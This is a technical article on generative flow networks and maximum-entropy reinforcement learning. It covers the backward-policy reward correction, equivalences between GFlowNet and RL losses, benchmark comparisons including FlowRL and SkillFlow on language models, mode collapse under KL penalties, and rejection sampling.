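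In the graph with three objects, a backward policy that splits flow equally sends half of $x_4$'s unit through $s_1$ and half through $s_2$. Each middle state then carries 1.5 units, and $Z$ is 3. From $s_1$, the forward policy goes to $x_3$ with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3 and to $x_4$ with probability 1/3. Since it picks $s_1$ and $s_2$ equally often, all three objects have probability 1/3. If the backward policy instead sends all of $x_4$'s flow through $s_1$, then $s_1$ carries 2 units and $s_2$ carries 1. The forward policy now picks $s_1$ with probability 2/3 and never builds $x_4$ through $s_2$, but each object still has probability 1/3.

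### The corrected reward

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that soft values can also give sampling in proportion to reward if the reward includes the backward policy. Their Theorem 1 assumes an acyclic graph and any fixed backward policy $P_B$. Each building step from $s$ to $s'$ receives a reward of $\log P_B(s|s')$, and finishing $x$ receives $\log R(x)$. With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting of later rewards, the optimal policy is exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy, and the soft values are $V(s)=\log F(s)$ and $Q(s,s')=\log F(s\to s')$.

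In the example with an equal split, both arrows into $x_4$ now carry a reward of log 1/2, or −0.69. The other arrows carry zero reward because each is the only one into its destination. At $s_1$ the two options contribute 1 and 0.5, so $\exp V(s_1)$ is 1.5, the same as the flow.

| Quantity | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| $\exp V$ at $s_1$ and at $s_2$ | 2 | 1.5 |
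| $\exp V$ at $s_0$ | 4 | 3 |
| Probability of $x_3$ | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probability of $x_4$ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability of $x_5$ | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The proof works backward from the finished objects, where $V(x)=\log R(x)=\log F(x)$. Take a state $s$ and assume that $V(s')=\log F(s')$ holds for every state one step further on. Then

$$Q(s,s')=\log P_B(s|s')+\log F(s')=\log F(s\to s'),$$

by the definition of the backward policy. Exponentiating and adding up over next steps gives the total flow out of $s$, so $V(s)=\log F(s)$. The optimal policy $\exp(Q-V)$ is therefore $F(s\to s')/F(s)$, which is $P_F$. Because the graph has no cycles, the argument reaches every state after finitely many steps.

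Tiapkin and colleagues recount that, before this result, *Flow Network based Generative Models* had established the link for trees and the $n(x)R(x)$ bias elsewhere, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) had concluded that no equivalence existed beyond trees. The bias calculation was correct, but it was a mistake to infer from one reward's failure that every reward would fail. On a tree, each state has a single predecessor, so $P_B$ is always 1, its logarithm is zero, and the corrected reward reduces to the old one.

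The reward in Theorem 1 can be written down without already knowing the optimal policy, using only $R$ and a backward policy that the designer is free to choose, such as an equal split. It doesn't require counting paths, which would be infeasible for large molecules. This is why the equivalence isn't trivial, even though any policy that gives every step some probability is optimal for some maximum-entropy problem. Setting the reward for each step to $\log\pi(s'|s)$ makes $\pi$ the optimum, but this requires already knowing $\pi$.

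The correction also changes how to read the 2021 comparison between GFlowNets and PPO. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, point out that the PPO in that comparison lacked the intermediate rewards. They also describe it as having no entropy term, which would make its optimum the single object with the highest reward. Tiapkin and colleagues describe the same experiment as using an entropy weight below 1. On either account, PPO's target distribution differed from the GFlowNet's, so the lower variety of PPO's samples can't show that reinforcement learning is unable to sample in proportion to reward.

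### How an imperfect policy scores

A trained network will rarely reach the optimum exactly. Proposition 1 of Tiapkin and colleagues gives the score of any policy $\pi$ on the corrected problem:

$$V^\pi(s_0)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q^\pi\|q_B).$$

Here $q^\pi$ is the policy's distribution over complete paths. The target $q_B$ is the distribution obtained by drawing an object in proportion to its reward and then taking it apart with $P_B$. The formula holds because the rewards along a path add up to the logarithm of the product of $R(x)$ and the backward probabilities, which equals $\log(Z q_B)$, and the entropy bonuses contribute the average of $-\log q^\pi$. The identity for a single choice therefore applies, with whole paths as the options.

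The KL divergence between two distributions over paths is at least as large as the KL divergence between the distributions over objects that those paths produce. So if a policy's score is within 0.1 of $\log Z$, the KL divergence of its object distribution from $R(x)/Z$ is at most 0.1. But a policy can sample objects exactly in proportion to $R(x)$ and still have a poor score.

The three-object graph already contains such a case. With the equal split kept in the reward, a policy can sample each object with probability 1/3 but always build $x_4$ through $s_1$. Its distribution over objects is correct, but its objective value falls short of log 3 by $\frac13\log 2$, or 0.231. The uncorrected policy, which gives $x_4$ a probability of 1/2, falls short by only 0.059. The corrected objective is therefore higher for the biased sampler than for the unbiased one, because it also depends on the route.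 This doesn't affect the distribution over objects at the exact optimum, but if training stops early or the network can't represent the optimum, a higher score need not mean a better distribution.

### Temperature and randomness

The correction has to match the temperature. Tiapkin and colleagues note that solving their problem with $\lambda\ne1$ is equivalent to dividing every reward by $\lambda$ and keeping the entropy weight at 1. Dividing $\log R(x)$ by $\lambda$ only raises the reward to the power $1/\lambda$, but dividing $\log P_B$ by $\lambda$ makes the correction inexact. If $n$ paths lead to an object and the backward policy gives each of them the same probability, a factor of $n^{1-1/\lambda}$ remains. The correction is therefore too weak when $\lambda>1$ and too strong when $\lambda<1$. In the example, $x_4$ has a probability of 41% at $\lambda=2$ and 20% at $\lambda=1/2$.

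The remedy is to multiply the correction by $\lambda$. Deleu and colleagues prove a general version for any utility $u(x)$ and any temperature. If the rewards along every complete path add up to

$$u(x)+\lambda\sum_t\log P_B(s_t|s_{t+1}),$$

where the sum runs over the building steps, then the optimal policy samples $x$ in proportion to $\exp(u(x)/\lambda)$. If the whole utility arrives at the end and each step carries its own share of the correction, the soft value of a state is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of its flow.

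This theorem depends only on the total reward along each path, which is useful when partial objects already have scores. Suppose a program builds a network of causal links one link at a time, and every partial network is a valid answer. A designer can then reward each step with the change in utility instead of giving the entire reward at the end. The learner gets earlier feedback, and the final distribution stays the same. The backward probabilities may also depend on the rest of the path, as long as they define a proper distribution over the paths to each object.

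All of these results require deterministic steps, meaning that choosing to add a fragment always adds that fragment. Deleu and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to guarantee that a suitable policy exists when outcomes are random and an object can be built in several ways. The requirement is rarely a limitation for construction problems, because the designer usually writes the rules.

### Learned backward policies

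So far the backward policy has stayed fixed while the forward policy learns. In practice researchers often train both together, which can speed up learning. The rewards $\log P_B$ then change during training, so the problem is no longer an ordinary maximum-entropy one. Tiapkin and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their result. They suggested treating joint training as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other looks for a good policy under them.

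Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization*, return to the KL divergence between the two path distributions and minimize it over both policies. If the divergence reaches zero, the forward policy samples objects in proportion to reward, whichever backward policy training has settled on. Their method alternates between two steps:

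1. Draw paths from the forward policy and adjust the backward policy to make those paths more probable.
2. Improve the forward policy on the maximum-entropy problem that the new backward policy defines.

Each update is meant to lower the same divergence, so if this is a game, it is a cooperative one. Solving each step exactly would end the process after one round, because every fixed backward policy has a forward policy that matches it perfectly. The method instead takes a single small gradient step on each policy, and the rewards keep shifting until both policies stop changing.

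Learning the backward policy also removes the penalty for route choices that don't affect the objects' probabilities. For the policy that always builds $x_4$ through $s_1$, the shortfall drops from 0.231 to zero once the backward policy learns to take $x_4$ apart the same way. The biased policy's shortfall stays at 0.059 because no backward policy can correct for sampling $x_4$ half the time. With a fully flexible backward policy, the divergence between path distributions can fall to exactly the divergence between object distributions, leaving only errors in the objects' probabilities.

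Other methods choose the backward policy for a specific purpose. Gritsaev and colleagues describe a proposal by Mohammadpour and colleagues to set $P_B(s|s')=n(s)/n(s')$, where $n(s)$ counts the paths from the start to $s$. Multiplying these fractions along a path to $x$ leaves $1/n(x)$, so all paths to the same object become equally likely. This choice maximizes the entropy of the paths and amounts to dividing each object's reward by its number of paths. Where the counts are too large to compute, a network can learn their logarithms. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) treats the choice of backward policy as its own reinforcement learning problem, coupled to the training of the forward policy.

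### Graphs with cycles

The proof by backward induction needs a graph in which no path returns to an earlier state. A Rubik's Cube breaks that condition because a turn can be reversed, and so does any construction process that allows pieces to be removed. *Generative Flow Networks* describes a simple fix, adding a step counter to each state. The cube after three turns then counts as a different state from the same cube after five, so no path can return to an earlier state, but the number of states becomes infinite.

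Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments*, extend the theorem directly to cyclic graphs, but they first have to change the definition of flow. Consider a line of states from the start through $a$, $b$ and $c$ to a finish, with an extra arrow from $c$ back to $b$. Suppose the backward policy at $b$ is equally likely to go to $a$ or to $c$, and the final reward is 1. The matching forward policy goes from $c$ to the finish half the time and back to $b$ otherwise. If flow is defined as the probability that a path crosses an arrow, it is not conserved at $b$, because the arrows into $b$ have probabilities of 1 and 1/2 while the arrow out has a probability of 1. Flow is conserved when it is defined as the average number of crossings, which is two into $b$ and two out. The two definitions agree on an acyclic graph because no path can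 cross an arrow twice.

The correction has an additional role here. With it, the soft Bellman equation at $c$ is

$$\exp V(c)=1+\tfrac12\exp V(b),$$

and $V(b)=V(c)$, because $b$ has only one way forward. The solution is $\exp V(c)=2$, which matches the average number of visits. Without the correction the equation would be $\exp V(c)=1+\exp V(c)$, which no finite value satisfies. A policy could earn an unlimited entropy bonus by going round the loop more and more often. The negative rewards $\log P_B$ make each extra lap costly enough to prevent this.

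The extended theorem assumes a fixed backward policy that gives every arrow a positive probability, which ensures that the average path length is finite. Because a cycle has no last state from which to start an induction, Morozov and colleagues instead prove that the soft Bellman equations have a unique solution on graphs with cycles. They then show that a policy's score is $\log Z$ minus the KL divergence between path distributions, as in the acyclic case.

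Finite paths can still be very long. On a four-dimensional grid with 20 positions per side, a nearly uniform backward policy led to paths so long that the researchers had to learn the backward policy instead. The average path length equals the total flow through the intermediate states divided by $Z$, so they added a penalty on flow to the training objective. Too strong a penalty distorts the sampling. When they sampled orderings of 20 items, increasing the penalty 100-fold shortened the average path from about 7.6 steps to 3.2 but raised the error in the average reward from 3.5% to 6.4%.

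Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, prove that a GFlowNet that samples correctly with the least possible flow uses only shortest paths from the start to each object. Its backward policy gives many arrows zero probability, which the 2025 theory ruled out, so they require only that the average path length be finite. In reward terms, a step with zero backward probability earns minus infinity, so it is excluded. Each remaining step leads exactly one step further from the start, so there are no cycles and the original acyclic theorem applies. On a graph of Rubik's Cube positions that starts from the solved cube, the forward policy scrambles the cube to a random position in as few turns as possible, and the backward policy solves it.

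## Do GFlowNets and maximum-entropy RL differ in practice?

The theorems so far describe exact optima, which large networks rarely reach, so two training methods that share an optimum could still learn at different speeds or get stuck at different suboptimal solutions. GFlowNets and maximum-entropy RL are less likely to differ in these ways because their main training losses are the same formulas in different notation. In the experiments, the definition of the reward and the length of path that a loss covers have mattered more than whether a method comes from the GFlowNet or the RL literature.

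### The same losses in two notations

Trajectory balance, the most widely used GFlowNet loss, checks one complete path at a time. If training has succeeded, the total flow $Z$ times the path's forward probability equals the object's reward times the path's backward probability. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two, with a learned estimate $Z_\theta$ in place of $Z$:

$$L_{\text{TB}}(\tau)=\delta(\tau)^2,\qquad \delta(\tau)=\log\frac{Z_\theta\prod_t P_F(s_{t+1}|s_t)}{R(x)\prod_t P_B(s_t|s_{t+1})}.$$

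Detailed balance checks a single step instead, and needs a learned flow $F_\theta(s)$ for every state:

$$L_{\text{DB}}(s,s')=\left(\log\frac{F_\theta(s)P_F(s'|s)}{F_\theta(s')P_B(s|s')}\right)^2.$$

In the graph with three objects of reward 1, two of the four paths lead to $x_4$. Suppose the policy follows each path with probability 1/4. With an equal-split backward policy and $Z_\theta=3$, $\delta$ is log 0.75, or −0.29, on the paths to $x_3$ and $x_5$, which the policy takes too rarely, and log 1.5, or 0.41, on the two paths to $x_4$. The average of $\delta$ is 0.059, which equals this policy's shortfall on the corrected RL objective.

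The RL counterpart is path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2017. It uses a learned value $V(s)$ and penalizes the square of

$$\Delta=-V(s_m)+V(s_n)+\sum_{t=m}^{n-1}\Big(r(s_t,s_{t+1})-\lambda\log\pi(s_{t+1}|s_t)\Big)$$

for any stretch of path from $s_m$ to $s_n$. Now insert the corrected reward $r=\lambda\log P_B$ and write $V$ as $\lambda\log F$. Every term has a factor of $\lambda$, and what remains is the logarithm of a ratio of flows. In their 2024 paper, Deleu and colleagues conclude that the path consistency loss is $\lambda^2$ times subtrajectory balance, the GFlowNet loss for partial paths. On complete paths this becomes trajectory balance.

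Detailed balance corresponds to soft Q-learning, which trains a network to satisfy the soft Bellman equations by moving $Q(s,s')$ toward $r(s,s')+V(s')$. Tiapkin and colleagues consider a "dueling" network, with one output for the value of a state and another for the relative merit of each step. At $\lambda=1$ this network represents $Q(s,s')$ as $V(s)+\log\pi(s'|s)$. Substituting $\log F$ for $V$ and $\log P_B$ for $r$ turns the squared error between $Q(s,s')$ and its target into $L_{\text{DB}}$. The remaining differences are technical, in that soft Q-learning usually takes $V(s')$ from an older copy of the network and reuses stored steps, and the backward policy stays fixed in this correspondence.

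A third match holds when the policy trains only on paths it has just sampled. The gradient of $\delta^2$ with respect to the forward policy is $2\delta\,\nabla\log P_F(\tau)$. Its average over those paths is twice the gradient of the KL divergence of the policy's path distribution from the target, so gradient descent raises the soft value. The estimate $\log Z_\theta$ doesn't change this average, because $\nabla\log P_F$ averages to zero, but it does affect the noise in the gradient. In RL, such a term is called a baseline, and the whole procedure is an ordinary policy gradient.

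That derivation holds the sampled paths fixed while differentiating the loss, which omits a second term of the full gradient. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, show that this term lowers the average loss by steering the policy away from paths with large errors, without correcting those errors. Reversing its sign would make the policy sample paths with large errors more often, including paths that are already too common. They therefore reverse it only where $\delta$ is negative, which in the example gives an extra push to $x_3$ and $x_5$. In a simplified model where every path's probability can change freely, they prove that the new rule has the same unique equilibrium as trajectory balance, apart from degenerate solutions that give some path zero probability.

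### Relative trajectory balance

The same thing happened again with a loss for fine-tuning. Relative trajectory balance, which Venkatraman and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts a pretrained model $\pi_0$ so that it samples in proportion to $b(x)\exp(u(x)/\lambda)$, where $b$ is the pretrained model's distribution over finished objects. It is meant for models that work in many steps, such as diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. Its error term is

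$$\Delta_{\text{RTB}}=\log\frac{\prod_t\pi_0(s_{t+1}|s_t)}{Z\prod_t\pi(s_{t+1}|s_t)}+\frac{u(x)}{\lambda}.$$

Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, compare this with the error term in Trust-PCL, the KL-penalized version of path consistency learning. If the rewards along a path add up to $u(x)$ and the starting value is $\lambda\log Z$, the proof takes one line:

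$$\Delta_{\text{Trust-PCL}}=-\lambda\log Z+u(x)+\lambda\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_0(s_{t+1}|s_t)}{\pi(s_{t+1}|s_t)}=\lambda\,\Delta_{\text{RTB}}.$$

Squaring gives a factor of $\lambda^2$, which the paper writes as $\alpha^2$. No backward policy appears here, even when several paths lead to the same object, because fine-tuning multiplies the base probability of every path to $x$ by the same factor. The total over those paths is therefore $b(x)$ times that factor.

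| GFlowNet loss | RL counterpart | Unit that the loss checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | Path consistency learning | Complete path |
| Subtrajectory balance | Path consistency learning | Any stretch of path |
| Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning with a dueling network | Single step |
| Modified detailed balance (every state is a valid object) | Soft Q-learning written in terms of the policy | Single step |
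| Trajectory balance on the policy's own samples | Policy gradient with $\log Z_\theta$ as baseline | Complete path |
| Relative trajectory balance | Trust-PCL | Complete path |

The equivalence conflicted with a published result from Venkatraman and colleagues, who had reported that RL with a KL penalty is inaccurate even on a simple two-dimensional problem. In that problem, the pretrained model samples evenly from 25 Gaussian clusters, and the target distribution weights them unequally. Relative trajectory balance recovered the target, while REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient method, missed some of the clusters when trained with a KL penalty.

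Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to the reward. The REINFORCE runs had used $\exp(u)$ where the theory requires $u$, so their target was proportional to $b(x)\exp(\exp(u(x))/\lambda)$. This again confuses reward with log reward, probably because "reward" means $\exp(u)$ in the GFlowNet literature and $u$ in the RL literature. At $\lambda=1$, clusters with GFlowNet rewards of 1 and 10 should differ in weight by a factor of 10, but under the mistaken target they differ by a factor of $e^9$, or about 8,100. With rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, the mistake instead shrinks the factor from 9 to 2.2.

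With the right reward, REINFORCE reproduced the target about as well as relative trajectory balance did. But the rerun also collected samples with the same exploratory policy as relative trajectory balance, reweighted them to correct for this, and moved the KL penalty into the reward, so it is unclear how much each change helped. The algebra alone is still enough to discredit the original comparison, because even a perfect optimizer of the original reward would have missed the target.

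### Corrected RL on the GFlowNet benchmarks

The 2021 experiments on molecules and grids had a similar flaw, since PPO ran without the path correction and with too little weight on entropy. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that soft actor-critic, another maximum-entropy method in that comparison, also lacked the correction, and that its entropy weight changed during training. With an entropy weight of 0.1, for instance, an uncorrected method would target the tenth power of the reward and keep the full bias toward objects with many paths.

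Tiapkin and colleagues repeated the comparison with the corrected reward, using Munchausen DQN as the RL method. This is a form of soft Q-learning that also penalizes departures from a recent copy of the policy. Part of the entropy weight $\lambda$ goes to this penalty, so they had to raise $\lambda$ to compensate. If half goes to the penalty, $\lambda$ must be 2 to leave an effective weight of 1.

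The first experiments used hypergrids, in which a policy starts at one corner of a grid and repeatedly moves one step along some axis or stops. The reward is high near the corners and very low in between. Because the grids are small enough to compute $Z$ exactly, the researchers could measure the distance between the target distribution and the policy's last 200,000 samples. With a uniform backward policy, the RL method, Munchausen DQN, converged faster than trajectory balance, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance on two- and four-dimensional grids. Learning the backward policy sped up the GFlowNet losses, and subtrajectory balance then converged faster than Munchausen DQN in some cases.

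The second test was the search for molecules that bind to soluble epoxide hydrolase, with about $10^{16}$ states and between 100 and 2,000 possible steps from each. The researchers measured the correlation between a molecule's log reward and the log probability that the trained policy gave it. Munchausen DQN achieved a higher correlation than trajectory balance and detailed balance, and roughly the same correlation as subtrajectory balance. It also found more distinct groups of high-scoring molecules than any of the other three.

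In the third test, the policy built 120-bit strings by filling in blocks in any order, and the reward fell exponentially with the distance to the nearest of 60 hidden strings. The RL method again did about as well as the best GFlowNet loss, or better, except with six-bit blocks, where subtrajectory balance did best. This test doesn't measure the effect of the path correction, because every string has the same number of paths for a given block size.

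The results refute the claim that maximum-entropy RL is unsuited to these problems. They are weaker evidence that it is better than GFlowNets, because the researchers tried several RL methods and reported the strongest one in the main comparison.

In the 2024 paper, Deleu and colleagues tested the equivalences more directly by comparing each GFlowNet loss with its RL counterpart. The first task was to sample one of five values for each of six variables, in any order, under four patterns of dependence between the variables. Trajectory balance and path consistency learning gave similar results over 20 random seeds and did best overall. Detailed balance and soft Q-learning also gave results similar to each other. The second task was to sample networks of causal links among five variables in proportion to their posterior probability. The matching losses again performed similarly, while soft actor-critic,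 which has no GFlowNet counterpart, was unstable and did worse on average.

In the third, larger task, the policies built evolutionary trees for six sets of species, with higher rewards for trees that require fewer mutations. For 1,000 random trees in each set, the researchers computed the correlation between log reward and log probability under the trained policy, which would be 1 for a perfect sampler.

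| Dataset | Trajectory balance | Path consistency | Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Corresponding GFlowNet and maximum-entropy RL losses never differ by more than 0.05, and neither version is consistently better. The length of path used in the loss makes a larger difference. On the third dataset, the two losses computed on single steps beat the two computed on whole paths by more than 0.2, while on the six-variable task the whole-path losses did better. Practitioners therefore have to choose a path length based on the problem.

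The RL view had a practical benefit in these runs because it needed fewer parameters. Detailed balance normally uses separate networks for the policy and the flow, while soft Q-learning gets both from a single network, which did about as well.

### PPO and actor-critic methods

Most GFlowNet losses train all the flows to be consistent with one another. Policy gradient methods instead evaluate the current policy and improve it in small steps. This avoids a weakness of trajectory balance, which learns slowly while its estimate of $\log Z$ is wrong.

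Zykova-Myzina and colleagues adapted PPO, which had done badly in 2021, to the corrected problem and called the result Ent-PPO. PPO saves effort by updating the policy several times on each batch of samples. In maximum-entropy RL, the entropy bonuses in a batch are computed from the policy that produced it, so they are outdated after the first update. Their derivation corrects for this by adding a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the old policy, always with a weight of 1.

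PPO's usual clipping, which removes the incentive to move a probability too far in one update, is still needed to keep updates small, because the best policy under the KL penalty may be far from the old one. The experiments supported both parts of the analysis. Removing the KL penalty made little difference with four passes over each batch, but with 16 or 32 passes the policy settled further from the target. Removing the clipping made training unstable at eight passes and caused it to fail completely at 16 or 32.

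With a single pass per batch, the method reduces to a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. Even this version matched or beat the GFlowNet losses on a hypergrid and two sequence-design problems, for the same number of reward evaluations. On the soluble epoxide hydrolase task, Ent-PPO with eight passes had the highest evidence lower bound and did best on a companion measure that penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to molecules in a reference dataset. It still led when the GFlowNet losses also got several updates per batch. PPO failed on this task in 2021 but led on it in 2026, after a change to its objective. However, each curve averages only three runs. The researchers also note that TRPO, an older policy gradient method, performed differently in their setup than in the paper that first applied it to GFlowNets, so implementation details matter.

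Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to evaluate the policy. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026) show in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* that a GFlowNet loss can train this critic. Under a fixed policy, the true value of a state is $\log F^*(s)$, the logarithm of the correct flow, minus the KL divergence between the policy's and the target's distributions over paths from that state. They prove that requiring flows to balance on average over the fixed policy's paths determines exactly this value. Subtrajectory balance, which updates the policy and the flow together in standard GFlowNet training, therefore trains a critic if it updates only the flow.

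This critic can learn together with a backward policy and can use data from other policies, which was difficult with earlier critics. Niu and colleagues report more reliable training on hypergrids, biological sequences and Bayesian networks. In tests by Zykova-Myzina and colleagues, the method did slightly worse than generalized advantage estimation, the standard RL technique for the same job.

### Rewards raised to a power

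Few of these applied samplers draw objects in proportion to the original score. In the molecule experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues trained on the score raised to the power 4, 8, 10 or 16, which corresponds to temperatures from 1/4 down to 1/16. If one molecule scores 8 and another scores 4, proportional sampling would draw the first twice as often. With the fourth power it appears 16 times as often, and with the sixteenth, 65,536 times.

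When rewards are raised to the tenth power, a molecule that scores 8 is only 3.8 times as likely to be sampled as one that scores 7, so the sampler still produces a varied set of molecules near the top. It rarely samples mediocre ones, which is what a chemist with a limited laboratory budget would want. But readers can learn little from a claim that a system "samples in proportion to reward" unless they also know the exponent.

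### Reward matching in language models

Language models write from left to right, so the path correction vanishes and the comparison with RL should be simpler. On mathematics, *FlowRL* reports an average lead of 10 points over GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 35.6%, against 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO.

The averages also conceal large differences between the mathematics benchmarks. These are the accuracies in percent for the larger model, averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

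| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.6 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| MATH-500 | 52.5 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Minerva | 27.0 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 38.2 |
| Olympiad | 21.4 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 51.8 |

FlowRL's lead comes mostly from the last three rows. On Minerva, the model did worse after GRPO training than before it, which suggests the GRPO run was a weak baseline. In a separate test on programming problems, FlowRL beat PPO by smaller margins, such as 37.4% to 35.1% on LiveCodeBench.

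Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the diversity of solutions to AIME problems. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best. That fits the theory, although the scores depend on what one model classifies as a different approach.

All the methods had the same starting models, training problems, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, but their targets differed. FlowRL's target is the base model's distribution times $\exp(15\hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward after subtracting the mean of a group of eight answers and dividing by the standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are correct, $\hat r$ is 1 for those and −1 for the rest, so the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. FlowRL also divides log probabilities by the length of the answer, which makes the target even sharper. In effect, the target excludes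 wrong answers and keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers of equal length, so most of the variety FlowRL preserves was already in the base model.

PPO or GRPO with a suitably weighted KL penalty could target much the same distribution, but the baselines used standard recipes. The experiment therefore shows that one complete recipe beat others. It doesn't show whether the flow-based loss was the reason. FlowRL's own tests suggest that engineering matters. Without a correction for samples from a slightly older version of the model, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's.

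*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies reward matching to AI agents. A trainable model with 9 billion parameters directs a second, frozen model through tasks such as online shopping and software repair, drawing on a library of short written tips that grows during training. The stated target is to sample action sequences in proportion to a power of the reward. With the same model and training data, SkillFlow beat GRPO and two of its relatives on all 14 benchmarks. It solved 70.0% of the problems on the 2026 AIME, compared with 53.3% for GRPO and 63.3% for the better of its relatives. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for GRPO and 87.5% for the better relative.

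These gains are larger than FlowRL's, but proportional sampling seems to account for little of them. SkillFlow also trains a backward policy, which uses the result of each action to estimate how much that action contributed, and it uses these estimates to choose which tips to add or remove. The full system outperforms GRPO by an average of 11.2 points across the 14 benchmarks. Without the backward policy, the average lead falls to 2.0 points, and there is no lead on three benchmarks, including WebShop.

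SkillFlow's loss also doesn't exactly match its stated target. An agent's history can have only one predecessor, so a true backward policy would always assign that predecessor a probability of 1, but SkillFlow's backward policy assigns probabilities to actions. When the loss reaches zero, the probability of sampling a sequence is therefore proportional to its reward raised to a power, times the product of those learned probabilities, which can differ between sequences.

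### When a KL penalty leaves only one mode

Researchers who favor reward matching often say reward maximization causes collapse onto a single kind of answer. Sinha and colleagues blame the expected-return objective itself and say the KL penalty needs careful tuning to counteract it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues the opposite with a short proof. The optimum with a KL penalty is the base distribution times an exponential, which is never zero, so every answer the base model could give keeps some probability.

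The proof is correct, but "some probability" may be too little to matter. Suppose the base model writes one kind of correct solution 100 times as often as another. If both receive the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio of 100 to 1 at every temperature, so a batch of eight answers will usually contain only the common kind. If the common kind also scores 0.1 higher and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the ratio grows by a factor of $e^{10}$ to about 2.2 million to 1. No realistic number of samples would then include the second kind. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that the usual KL penalty does not stop a model from losing strategies, because training settles on a Boltzmann distribution. The paper proposes a penalty that balances the strategies directly.

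*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another cause of collapse, which applies when the network can't represent the optimum. If valid answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the optimum at a low temperature is close to the base model with its invalid answers removed, so it is as varied as the valid answers themselves. But among the policies that the network can represent, a low temperature makes even a slight gain in validity outweigh a large loss of variety.

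For example, suppose one policy produces valid answers 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the base model. Another repeats a few safe answers, which are valid 99.9% of the time, and has a divergence of 10. If the objective is validity minus $\lambda$ times the divergence, the repetitive policy scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.049/9, or about 0.005. The objective can therefore favor a policy that has lost most of the base model's variety, even though developers add the penalty to preserve it.

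This second route is also a danger for reward matching. FlowRL minimizes the same KL divergence from a sharp target, and replacing the RL objective with a squared balance loss doesn't enlarge the set of policies a network can represent. Testing whether the loss itself preserves variety requires giving both methods the same base model, reward and temperature. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues did this for molecules, and the policy gradient method covered the target better than the balance losses. The FlowRL and SkillFlow comparisons did not use the same temperature for all methods.

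## Can the same distribution be reached without optimizing a policy?

Proportional sampling doesn't require a trained policy. A program of a few lines can draw from the same distribution by picking options at random and rejecting most of them. Another method recovers a GFlowNet's flows by measuring how well a completely random policy performs. Both methods match the regularized objective when the choice alone determines the outcome, but they can differ from it when chance also affects the outcome.

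### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling needs a supply of draws from the base distribution $b$ and a number $R_{\max}$ that no reward exceeds. It repeats two steps until it has a result:

1. Draw an option $x$ from $b$.
2. Return $x$ with probability $R(x)/R_{\max}$. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

In any round, the chance of drawing $x$ and then returning it is $b(x)R(x)/R_{\max}$. The chance of returning anything at all is the sum of these terms, $Z_b/R_{\max}$, where $Z_b$ is the average reward under $b$. The option that finally comes out is therefore $x$ with probability

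$$\frac{b(x)R(x)/R_{\max}}{Z_b/R_{\max}}=\frac{b(x)R(x)}{Z_b},$$

which is proportional sampling. The rounds are independent, so earlier failures make no difference.

The expected number of draws is $R_{\max}/Z_b$, which for the thousand plans is 1,000/2.89, or 346. When the program draws a plan, it keeps an ordinary one with probability 1/1,000, a good one with probability 1/100, and the misjudged one with certainty. Proportional sampling also multiplies the misjudged plan's probability by 346. The two numbers are always equal because $R_{\max}/Z_b$ is also the largest density ratio of any option. This ratio appears again in the comparison with quantilizers.

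Setting $R_{\max}$ higher than necessary only wastes draws, but if it is too low, the program treats every reward above it as equal to it. With a bound of 10, the misjudged plan's share falls from 34.6% to 0.5%, and the program needs about five draws instead of 346. The lower bound improves the result here only because the one reward above 10 happens to be the false one.

The same procedure works on a language model, with $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the reward. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) gives the expected number of samples per acceptance as the maximum of $\exp(r/\beta)$, but this maximum should be divided by the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$. Adding a constant to every score would change the maximum but not the acceptance rate.

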